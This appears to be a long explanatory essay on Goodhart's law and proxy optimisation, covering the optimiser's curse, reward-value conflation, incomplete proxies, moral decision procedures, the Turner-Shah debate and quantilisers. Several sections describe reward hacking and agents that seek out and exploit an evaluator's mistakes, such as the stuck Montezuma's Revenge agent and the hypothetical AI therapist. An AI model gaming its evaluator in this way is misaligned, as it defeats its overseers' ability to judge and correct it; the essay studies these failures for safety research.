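The economist Charles Goodhart warned in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is too strong as a general rule, because a measure can still be worth using after selecting for high scores has made it much less accurate.

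### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an agent who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. Let $V_1, \dots, V_n$ be the true values of the options and $\hat V_1, \dots, \hat V_n$ the estimates. Let $i$ be the option that looks best and $j$ the one that really is best. Then

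$$E[\hat V_i] \;\ge\; E[\hat V_j] \;=\; V_j \;\ge\; E[V_i].$$

The first step holds because no option has a higher estimate than $i$. The second holds because the estimates are right on average, and the third because no option is worth more than $j$. So the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its value, and the two averages are equal only if the best option always has the highest estimate.

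In the simplest case, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because errors then change the choice less often.

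| Gap between one true value and the next | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007, after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation. The original paper gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

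Now suppose the manager has 1,000 applicants. Their true values follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and about two-thirds of them between −1 and 1. The errors in the interview scores follow the same distribution and are independent of the values. Each score is the sum of a value and an error, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the top score is on average 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58.

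How much of this is real? If $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of the values and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the errors, the average value of an applicant with a given score is

$$E[V \mid \hat V] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_e^2}\,\hat V .$$

The two variances are equal here, so half of any score is value and half is error. The best-looking applicant is worth about 2.29.

| Applicants | Top score | True value of the top scorer | True value of the best applicant |
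|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The manager's disappointment grows as she searches harder, but so does the value of the person she hires. An applicant chosen at random would be worth 0, so with 1,000 applicants the interviews gave her about 70% of the benefit of perfect knowledge. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse is an overoptimistic estimate, not a bad decision. The related *winner's curse* does cost money. A builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the work and has to do it at that price.

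If all the scores are equally reliable, the manager can correct for the curse by halving each one, which changes her expectations but not her choice. If some scores are less reliable, the correction reduces those more, which can change her choice too. Suppose one applicant scores 4 in an interview with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 on a work test with an error variance of 1/3. The formula multiplies the first score by 1/4 and the second by 3/4. The first applicant then has an expected value of 1 and the second 1.5, so she should hire the second.

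To make this correction, the manager must know how widely the true values and the errors vary. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an online post about choosing charities, argues that such corrections are often unrealistic when people don't understand their uncertainty well. A charity evaluator who doesn't know how large her errors are can't tell how far to shrink her estimates.

### When large errors are common

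Selection helped the manager because very large errors were about as rare as very large values. Suppose instead that her errors follow the Cauchy distribution, which has *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme results are fairly common. About one applicant in 30 then gets a score more than 10 too high, and about one in 300 gets one more than 100 too high. With normal errors, even a score 10 too high would practically never occur.

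The top score among 1,000 applicants is now typically around 460. No applicant is 460 standard deviations better than average, so a score that high comes almost entirely from error, and the manager learns almost nothing about the person from it. On average the top scorer is worth about 0.006, barely more than an applicant chosen at random. If the manager had interviewed only two people and hired the one with the higher score, she would have gained 0.24 on average, about 40 times as much.

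The errors in this example are unrelated to the values, so strong search can at worst waste the manager's time. It does harm if the applicants with the largest errors are also worse than average. For example, if most of the extreme scores belong to people who invented their careers, a search through thousands of applicants will reliably find a fraud.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on when optimising a proxy helps the true goal. The answer seems to depend mainly on whether the goal or the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal has the heavier tail. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the tail of the discrepancy gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and in some cases the expected value of the goal falls without limit. These results cover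 only particular families of distributions.

### Collecting value instead of reward

An agent can also go badly wrong with exact values if it adds them up over many steps. The value of a situation already includes later rewards, so the agent counts the same rewards repeatedly and may never earn them.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how bad this can be with an example that has only three states. We can picture the states as days in a writer's life. On most days she waits for an idea (the "common state", reward 0). Then she has a miserable day at her desk (the "instrumental goal", reward −1), followed by publication day (the "terminal goal", reward $M$).

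In each state she can choose to move or stay. If she chooses to move while waiting, an idea arrives with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise she waits another day. Moving from the desk always leads to publication, but she can stay there and revise forever. After publication she always goes back to waiting. She wants the highest long-run average reward per day.

Her best policy is always to move. A full cycle takes $1/\varepsilon + 2$ days on average and earns $M - 1$, so the average reward is

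$$r_* = \frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100$, she earns 19 every 102 days, or 0.186 a day. Her worst policy is to wait for an idea, sit down and never leave the desk, which earns −1 a day.

Since there is no final day, Marklund and colleagues define the value of a state as the total amount by which future rewards exceed the average rate $r_*$. Only differences between values matter, so the value of waiting can be set to 0. Being at the desk is then worth 18.63, because the writer avoids an average wait of 100 days, each of which falls 0.186 short of the average rate. Publication day is worth 19.81, so the desk has nearly the highest value of the three states even though it has the lowest reward.

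A proxy $\hat r$ *conflates* reward with value if it is a mixture of the two:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_* .$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the optimal value function, and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ are included because multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best. The table shows what happens in the writer's case as $\beta$ rises.

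| What the agent maximises | Waiting | Desk | Publication | Daily average, always moving | Daily average, staying at the desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | **0.19** | −1 |
| Proxy with β = 5% | 0 | −0.02 | 19.99 | **0.20** | −0.02 |
| Proxy with β = 10% | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | **0.96** |
| Value alone (β = 100%) | 0 | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | **18.63** |

The agent still follows the best policy with 5% conflation but follows the worst one with 10%, even though the proxy still makes publication about 20 times as rewarding as a day at the desk. According to the conditions in the extended version of the paper, the agent switches at about 6.1%. This threshold is roughly $1/M + \varepsilon$, so it falls as the final reward gets larger and harder to repeat.

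Marklund and colleagues' main theorem generalises this result for the three-state example. For any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, there are worlds with a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\varepsilon$ in which every policy that maximises the proxy earns an average of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

#### How a program learns the wrong reward

Conflation can come from a standard way of training AI systems. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and a program looks for a reward function that explains their choices. It assumes that someone prefers clip $h$ to clip $h'$ with probability

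$$\sigma\Bigl(\sum_t r(s_t) - \sum_t r(s'_t)\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

so a clip's appeal depends only on the rewards earned during it. But people also care about where a clip ends. In Marklund and colleagues' model, they judge a clip by the rewards earned along the way plus the value $V_*$ of the final state.

Suppose a viewer prefers a clip of the writer sitting down at her desk to one of her still waiting, because a book will follow. The program learns that sitting at a desk is rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The degree of conflation is then 100%. When $\varepsilon$ is 1/100, an agent that maximises this learned reward ends up with −1 a day for any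 $M$ above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

The viewers in this result judge the value of every state correctly. The program fails because it treats those judgements as judgements of reward.

Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and some states with high value but low reward are easy to revisit. They cite an agent trained to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. It had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward was high there and it could collect the reward for finishing the level only once. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns a reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist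 never moves on to the longer exercises that would cure him. They acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems.

#### Climbing and collecting

The same value function works well for choosing the next step. While waiting, the writer should try to reach the desk, because the desk is worth 18.63 and waiting is worth 0. At the desk she should publish, because publishing is worth 19.81, more than the desk's 18.63. An agent that always moves towards higher value follows the best policy, but one that tries to collect as much value as possible stays at the desk.

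Designers can therefore reward progress by giving bonuses for *increases* in value. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that bonuses of this kind don't change which policies are best. A writer who stays at her desk gets no bonus because her value isn't rising. Over a full cycle, the rises and falls cancel out. Another option is to reward each action by its *advantage*, which is its value minus that of the best action available. Publishing has an advantage of 0 and staying at the desk has an advantage of −1.19, so an agent can't gain by staying. Knox and others, cited by Marklund and colleagues, note that exact advantages preserve the best policies, but they also found that agents did poorly when the learned advantages were approximate.

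### When a proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also fail by leaving out part of what matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose proxy covers only some of them. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited. They prove that if the robot settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could raise the proxy further by moving resources from an omitted feature to one the proxy counts.

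Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 of each. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, and no feature can fall below zero, maximising it produces about 7.07 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

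In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth uses an even simpler model to ask when such a proxy does harm. The only things that matter are happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$. Neither can fall below zero, true value is $x + y$, and resources limit the possible combinations to those with

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20 .$$

The best state has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. Since beauty is hard to measure, an agent maximises happiness alone and ends with $\log_2 19$, or about 4.25, units of happiness and no beauty.

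If the world began with 3 each of happiness and beauty, true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it began with 2 of each, true value rises from 4 to 4.25. Even in the second case, the agent could have done better by stopping when happiness reached 4 and beauty was still at 2, for a total of 6. Gaining the last 0.25 of happiness removes all the remaining beauty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition for this kind of failure. Roughly, for any level of value, the states that reach that level within the resource limits must form a bounded region, so moving far enough in any direction either exceeds those limits or lowers value below that level. They proved that under this condition, maximising any incomplete proxy can make true value arbitrarily low, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

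Neth objects that the result depends heavily on the final proviso. His own example meets the condition, yet if happiness and beauty both start at 2, maximising happiness makes things better, because beauty can't fall below zero. He also argues that the condition excludes too many cases, since it can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose true value is $1/(1+e^{-(x+y)})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks every state exactly as $x + y$ does, so maximising happiness leads to the same poor result, but the condition is no longer met.

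Neth prefers two simpler conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: every state with the highest possible true value contains more than the minimum of some feature the proxy omits. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best state.
- *Actual Balance*: the world now contains more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and every possible state with the minimum of that feature is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves the world worse than it is today.

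Both conditions hold if the world starts with 3 of each, but only Minimal Balance holds if it starts with 2 of each. Neth also calculates that maximising happiness yields 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.40 less true value than the best state, so an agent should be willing to give up to 2.40 in value to find out how to maximise true value instead. Compared with doing nothing, maximising happiness loses 1.75 when the world starts with 3 of each and gains 0.25 when it starts with 2.

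Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. If maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, and the minimum of one of them is worse than the present, it follows immediately that maximising the proxy does harm. But people can use the condition to work out what to check. For example, a university department that rewards its staff for the number of papers they publish can ask whether it would be better off than now with many more papers of no significance. If not, there is a point beyond which it shouldn't push for more papers.

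The model also assumes that the agent can always trade a little of one feature for a little of another. If money saved by neglecting a park couldn't pay for anything that makes people happier, an agent maximising happiness would have no reason to neglect the park. The results describe only where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there.

### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer might try to avoid these failures by describing what she wants in more detail. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much detail would be enough for an agent that searches perfectly and judges only outcomes. On their account, the danger comes from skill in pursuing the wrong objective. They compare two robots that have no information about what the designer wants. One is controlled by a random, untrained network and will probably fall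 over and lie there, while the other is superintelligent and might rearrange the whole world to maximise a random reward function.

They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies somewhere between the results of these two agents. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; D\bigl(V^\dagger \,\|\, q\bigr)$$

bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the worlds it might face. The number $q$ reflects the value of maximising an arbitrary reward function, and $D$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so she has to identify many safe ones.

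If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel, which a designer could manage. Marklund and colleagues believe the real figure is far higher. For an AI system that maintains an energy company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

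These are guesses, and the theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is says nothing about any other. Real preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. They argue that the number of groups would still be too large but leave a fuller treatment for later. They also prove that, under a mild condition, an agent with even a tiny amount of information can improve on the starting point if it searches only weakly, though the proof doesn't show how to find the right search strength.

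### How often over-optimisation happens

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy harder lowers the true reward. They built many small simulated worlds, including grids, a path beside a cliff, random networks of states and branching trees. In each, they randomly drew a true reward function and an unrelated one, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies increasingly far from the true reward. They then computed policies that maximised each proxy more and more strictly, and recorded the true reward for each policy.

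In 19.3% of the experiments, fully optimising the proxy produced a lower true reward than some weaker optimisation, counting any drop, however small. Drops were less severe for agents with shorter horizons.

Their explanation is geometric. Imagine someone in a walled field who wants to get as far north as possible but has a faulty compass that sends her north-east. At first she makes progress. When she reaches the northern wall, she follows it whichever way takes her further north-east. If the wall slopes gently south as it runs east, she ends up moving back south. With a compass that was only slightly wrong, she would turn that way only if the wall ran almost exactly east to west, and she would then lose very little. The field represents the set of policies, the walls are the limits on what any policy can achieve, and the compass error is the angle between the proxy and the true reward.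 An agent that optimises harder meets more walls, and at each one it may turn in a direction that reduces the true reward.

These worlds were small and the proxies were random mixtures, whereas a designer would choose a proxy that seemed to track the goal, so we can't use the 19.3% figure to estimate how often real systems fail. Karwowski and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which Leo Gao and others trained language models against a learned reward model and scored them with a separate "gold standard" that stood in for the true goal. The gold-standard score rose and then fell as training continued. It fell less when the reward model was larger or had more training data, so better estimates made strong optimisation safer.

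### Does training ever reach its target?

These results assume that the agent maximises its proxy. Maier and colleagues argue that a trained system never quite does, and that this adds to the danger. They divide the shortfall into three parts, none of which is ever exactly zero in practice. Suppose the best possible program would misread 2% of letters, the best program within the designers' size limit would misread 3%, the one within that limit that does best on their limited training data would misread 5%, and the one their training actually produces would misread 6%. The *approximation error*, caused by the size limit, is then 1 percentage point. The *estimation error*, caused by the limited data, is 2 points, and the *optimisation error*, caused by imperfect training, is 1 point.

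Maier and colleagues conclude that what a system does will always differ from its stated objective, which differs from what its designers want. They argue that strong optimisation will plausibly turn these differences into serious failures, and that nobody can tell in advance at what point this will happen. They therefore argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation.

The first step is sound, but it shows only that the errors are above zero, not that they are large. The optimisation error can even help, because a system that falls short of maximising a flawed proxy has searched less hard. In the happiness example, an agent that stopped early did better than one that finished. The estimation error is more worrying because it changes what the system is trained to pursue. A program trained to recognise insects from photographs in which they always sat on leaves may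 have learned to look for leaves.

The argument's weakest step is the claim that harmful failure is the plausible default. It depends on the discrepancy between proxy and goal having a heavier tail than the goal. Maier and colleagues don't measure either tail, and say that nobody could, since the goal can't be written down. They support the claim by pointing out that the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves open. That makes harm a reasonable worry, but doesn't show that it is more likely than not. Their remedy is also hard to apply, because developers who don't know where the breaking point is can't tell whether a given limit lies below it.

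## Value as a standard of judgement and value as an aim

A flawed measure of value does the most harm when an agent tries to maximise it. The agent's designers could instead use the measure only to judge results and have the agent choose its actions some other way. Moral philosophers worked out a version of this idea for people, who often can't calculate the value of their acts even if they know what value is.

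### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Critics of consequentialism have long objected that nobody has time to work out the consequences of everything they do. In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales replied that this objection confuses a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes an act right, with a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing what to do. The shortest tour is the best one for a travelling salesman whether he finds it by measuring tours, by copying a colleague or by luck. Similarly, an act could be right because of its consequences even if the person who did it never thought about them.

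R. M. Hare built a theory on a similar distinction in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge, unlimited powers of thought and no human weaknesses, who could work out the best act in every situation. Ordinary people who tried this would run out of time, lack information and tend to favour themselves. Hare advises them to follow simple rules, such as keeping promises, nearly all the time. They should try to think like the archangel only when they are choosing their rules or when the rules conflict.

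Peter Railton applied the distinction to love in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). When a friend praises his character John for taking great care of his wife, Anne, John replies that he knows her needs better than anyone else does, so he is well placed to help her. Anne could reasonably be hurt by this answer. Another husband, Juan, looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. He also accepts a consequentialist criterion, but he doesn't consult it from day to day, and he would change how he lives if he came to think it morally indefensible. Railton calls someone like Juan a *sophisticated consequentialist*.

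Juan and Linda live apart for work. When Linda is miserable, Juan travels to see her, although the fare could have helped to pay for a well in a village suffering from drought. Suppose the visit does 3 units of good and the donation would have done 5. Juan's own criterion is to do the most good, so by that criterion he has acted wrongly. But if he made this comparison every time, he might lose the marriage. Over 20 such choices, always donating would do 40 more units of good than always visiting. If losing the marriage does 100 units of harm, Juan does more good by being devoted. Railton accepts that the best character for Juan to have may sometimes lead him to do the wrong thing. For much the same reason, a bounded agent's best policy can include an action that is worse than an available alternative.

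One objection is that a theory of this kind may require its followers to stop believing it. If everyone would act better without believing in consequentialism, consequentialists ought to give it up. Derek Parfit called such theories *self-effacing*. Bernard Williams called the political version "Government House utilitarianism", after colonial officials who might keep the true theory to themselves while the people they governed followed simple rules.

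Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity terribly unless people reason as Kant recommended. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. He argues that this affects when people should accept consequentialism, not whether it is true. Similarly, a nervous singer may perform better if she doesn't know how many people are listening, though her not knowing has no effect on how many there are.

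This answers the charge that the theory is false, but hiding the criterion still creates a practical problem. A husband who had forgotten why devotion was a good idea could not notice if it stopped being one. Juan avoids this by keeping the criterion in the background. Williams doubted that anyone can do so, because a person who sees his deepest attachments as useful devices no longer has them in the ordinary way. Whether people can do it is partly a question of psychology, and the answer may differ from person to person.

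Critics also object that choosing a procedure requires the calculation that the procedure was supposed to avoid. To compare devotion with calculation, Juan would have to predict the effects of each over a lifetime, which is harder than predicting the effects of one journey. But he only has to make this choice occasionally, and he can learn from other people's marriages. John Stuart Mill similarly wrote in the 1860s that humanity has had its whole past to learn how actions tend to turn out, and that sailors go to sea with the almanac already calculated. Juan also doesn't need the best possible procedure, only one that improves on what he does now. These answers work less well in new situations, where nobody has relevant experience.

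### Caring about more people or thinking further ahead

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat ethical theories themselves as decision procedures for agents with limited resources. Their model represents people, and anything else that matters morally, as points in a network, with links between those that affect each other. The *breadth* $b$ of an agent's reasoning is the number of points and links it keeps separate instead of lumping together. The *depth* $H$ is the number of steps for which it follows the consequences of an act. With a budget $B$, the agent can afford any combination that satisfies

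$$\alpha b + \beta b H^p \le B,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $p$ are constants that depend on the cost of representing the network and of predicting what happens in it. If all three equal 1 and the budget is 1,000, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 99 steps ahead. With a breadth of 100 it can look nine steps ahead, and with a breadth of 500 only one.

Kanwal and colleagues deliberately leave the computation needed to search for the best plan out of this formula. Including it makes the total grow much faster with depth than with breadth. Suppose an agent has two actions at each step and compares every action path, which takes $b \cdot H \cdot 2^H$ units of computation for breadth $b$ and depth $H$. With a limit of a million units, it can look 12 steps ahead with a breadth of 20, and still seven with a breadth of 1,000.

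The main example is a moderator on a social network with five users: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the groups. Polarisation spreads along the links. Sanctions reduce it at first but cause resentment that fades slowly. The moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. The table gives the value of each option, and higher numbers are better.

| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
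|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| No limit | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because the backlash comes later. She loses about 0.32 compared with the better option. A moderator who looks far ahead but treats the extremists and the connector as a single group has to sanction all three or none, so she can't choose the better option. She can lose just as much from this lack of breadth as the first moderator loses from lack of depth.

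Kanwal and colleagues then place several ethical theories on this map. Utilitarians add up the welfare of many people, which works best when people affect one another only weakly. Followers of strict rules save effort by ruling out many plans before comparing the rest. Contractualists, who ask whether an act can be justified to each person it affects, think deeply about a few people's objections. Virtue ethicists rely on trained dispositions, so they can act without looking ahead. People who share values can therefore disagree because they use their limited effort differently. In this model, *moral progress* includes losing less value than before with the same effort.

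This explains some disagreements well, but the map also includes theories with different aims. Suppose one policy gives three people 10, 10 and 1, and another gives each of them 5. A utilitarian prefers the first because its total is 21 rather than 15. The model's contractualist looks only at whoever does worst, and prefers the second. Each would still make the same choice with unlimited computing power, so limited resources can't explain why they differ. Kanwal and colleagues describe their versions of the theories as caricatures and accept that some disagreements are about welfare itself. Kantians would add that they keep promises because they owe it to people, not to save time.

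### Turner's argument against aiming at high scores

Juan accepts a standard for judging his life without aiming at it in each choice. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that AI systems should have a similar relationship to any function that evaluates their plans. His target was a design in which one part of an agent proposes plans and tries to get the highest possible score from another part, the evaluator. His argument has roughly five premises:

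1. Nobody can build an evaluator that scores every conceivable plan correctly.
2. Some of the plans it gets wrong score higher than any plan that does what the designers wanted.
3. An agent that aims for the highest score will choose one of these plans if it searches widely and skilfully enough.
4. An agent can plan well without this aim. People's values influence which plans they think of and which ones they pursue further.
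5. Values that work in this way don't have to be right about every conceivable plan.

Turner concludes that designers should give up on motivating agents to get high scores from evaluators, and should try to give them values directly.

He illustrates the contrast with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work. A clever enough boy would then look for whatever impressed her most, including ways to fool her. In the other version, she makes him care about working hard. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he expects that listening would distract him in mathematics, so he walks away. He doesn't first search for the plan his mother would rate highest, or even the plan he would rate highest himself.

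The third premise goes beyond the optimiser's curse, in which an agent picks overrated plans without meaning to. An agent that aims for a high score has a motive to look for the evaluator's mistakes, because exploiting them is the easiest way to get that score. This also differs from wireheading, because it can happen even when the agent can't change the evaluator. The evaluator could be a fixed mathematical rule, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while, and the agent would still look for plans that Einstein would overrate. Using its present evaluator doesn't by itself protect an observation-utility agent, since that evaluator can misjudge a plan without any tampering.

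For the fifth premise, Turner describes a person's liking for sweets as thousands of small influences on her decisions. One makes her reach for a sweet when she sees it, and another makes her plan a trip to the shop when she is hungry. If she lost some of these influences, she would still like sweets. No part of her brain calculates a score that she could maximise to find the best life for a lover of sweets. Someone who cares about diamonds can also predict that certain ways of thinking would fool her into accepting fakes. She has a reason to avoid those ways of thinking, because they would lead to fewer diamonds.

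Turner doesn't claim that every use of an evaluator is dangerous. People can use scores to train an agent without making high scores its aim, and an agent that considers a few plans and picks the one that seems best isn't necessarily trying to find the highest score. He accepts that a safe evaluator could exist in principle, but he put the probability at about 95% that people would fail to train one that could withstand an equally intelligent agent, and at about 90% if the evaluator were somewhat more intelligent than the agent.

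### The replies

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the danger was real but doubted that changing the agent's motive would remove it. He argued that any agent that can achieve a lot must select very strongly among possible plans. If that selection is slightly off target, the results can be bad whether the agent aims at a score or at diamonds.

Suppose an agent overrates one plan in a billion so much that it looks better than every plan the agent judges accurately. An agent that considers five random plans per decision will find such a plan about once in 200 million decisions. One that considers ten billion will almost certainly find one in any given decision. Calling the agent's motive "diamonds" instead of "high scores" doesn't change these figures, as long as the plans come from the same source.

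Turner denies that they would come from the same source. A vegan and a businessman think of different plans, because each has spent years learning about what he cares about. An agent that learned to get high scores would have practised studying its evaluator, while one that learned to make diamonds would have practised making diamonds. One of Turner's defenders compared this with generating 10,000 pictures of faces and keeping the five that a face-recognition program scores highest. He expected those five to show real faces, because the generator hardly ever produces anything else, whereas a search over all possible images would find meaningless patterns that the program mistakes for faces.

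Turner's opponent accepted the prediction but pointed out that choosing one picture from 10,000 is only modest selection, equivalent to about 13 yes-or-no choices. If it took 40 such choices to reach a misleading pattern, the method would be safe only up to that point. Turner's defence therefore depends on how much the agent searches as well as on where its plans come from.

Shah also gave an example of errors that an agent with good motives could find by accident. An AI that values diamonds runs so many factories that even a 0.001% saving is worthwhile. It thinks of a cheaper process that leaves slight impurities, which raises the question of whether the products are still diamonds. The AI's search for savings leads it to exactly the cases where its concept of a diamond is least reliable. Turner's side answered that this agent would want to get the question right and would work on it, whereas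 an agent that only wanted a high score would welcome a mistake that raised its score. Shah replied that an evaluator could also reject plans that exploit its mistakes and give high scores to plans that improve it.

Turner himself raised the concern that becoming more intelligent might amount to considering more options, which would bring back the original problem. He answered that an agent that cared about diamonds wouldn't choose to become "smart" in a way that made it fool itself. This assumes that the agent can tell in advance which improvements are safe. Shah suspected that several of the people he knew of would damage themselves if they could edit their own brains, even though they did not want to be fooled.

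Critics also found Turner's alternative underspecified. The mother in his example simply has a son with the right values, and Shah asked how she gave them to him. She might instead produce a boy who values doing difficult things, takes harder and harder courses, and fails them. Similarly, a trainer who rewarded an agent for diamonds could sometimes be fooled by a picture of one and teach the agent to value pictures. Turner answered that values needn't be perfect, since people who love their mothers in slightly different ways all still love them. Shah accepted that small gaps do little harm, but he worried about values that point at the wrong thing, because they would direct all of the agent's planning.

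Turner suggested starting with a program already trained on other material and rewarding it when it collects diamonds, though he acknowledged open questions about this. He also sketched a planner that starts with the plan of doing nothing, generates five changes at a time and accepts the first that seems to lead to more diamonds. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary consequentialist planner with an evaluator. Turner replied that the planner and evaluator can't be neatly separated, because the same training shapes both.

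Both designs need training that produces the intended motive, but the design that aims at scores also needs an evaluator that the agent can't fool. Turner's defenders counted this as an extra problem and so favoured values. Shah argued that both designs depend on good evaluation, because trainers who can't evaluate plans accurately will reward the wrong ones and so fail to instil the right values. By the end of the exchange, he and the defender who had pressed him hardest agreed that neither design was obviously better. Shah said that if he had to choose, he would use an agent that aims at scores for tasks where people don't yet know what they want, because they can change the evaluator later.

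The argument gives a good reason not to search all possible plans for the one that a flawed evaluator scores highest. It doesn't show that an agent with values will search safely, since that depends on its training and how much it searches. Some designers try to control the amount of search directly.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantiliser* in 2015. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), uses the example of a program told to win money on the stock market to show the problem with maximising. If the program maximises only its winnings, it takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

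A quantiliser needs a *base distribution* $D$, a source of actions that people trust, such as the trades human traders make. It ranks these actions by estimated value, keeps the best fraction $q$, and draws one at random with the same relative probabilities as in $D$. If $q$ is 1%, it acts like a trader whose choice happens to be among the best 1% by the quantiliser's estimates. If $q$ is 100%, it imitates the traders. As $q$ approaches zero, it approaches an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action a trader might take.

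No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Let $c(a)$ be any harm that action $a$ does but the estimate ignores, with $c(a)$ never below zero. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantiliser picks $a$, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

Suppose one human trade in a million causes a crash that costs £1 billion. The expected harm is £1,000 per trade. With $q$ at 1%, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most £100,000 per trade, even if every trade that causes a crash also has a very high estimated value. A maximiser might choose such a trade every time. The bound holds even if nobody knows which trades are dangerous or how they cause harm. No other rule that guarantees this bound for every possible harm has a higher expected score.

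Demski and Garrabrant compare this with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. If the quantiliser picks at random from the best-looking 100 of 10,000 apples, the chance that it picks the rotten one is at most 1 in 100. A maximiser would certainly pick the rotten one if it looked best.

The value a quantiliser gives up depends on how wrong the estimates can be. The manager with 1,000 applicants could choose at random from those with the best interview scores. The table gives the average value of the person she would hire.

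| The manager picks from | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The top 500 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| The top 100 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| The top 10 | 1.87 | 0.03 |
| The highest scorer only | 2.29 | 0.006 |

If the errors are normal, she loses almost half of what she could have gained by choosing from the top 100. If they are heavy-tailed, she gains more than 50 times as much as she would by hiring the top scorer. But she needs some idea of the errors to set $q$, and choosing from the top ten would protect her very little.

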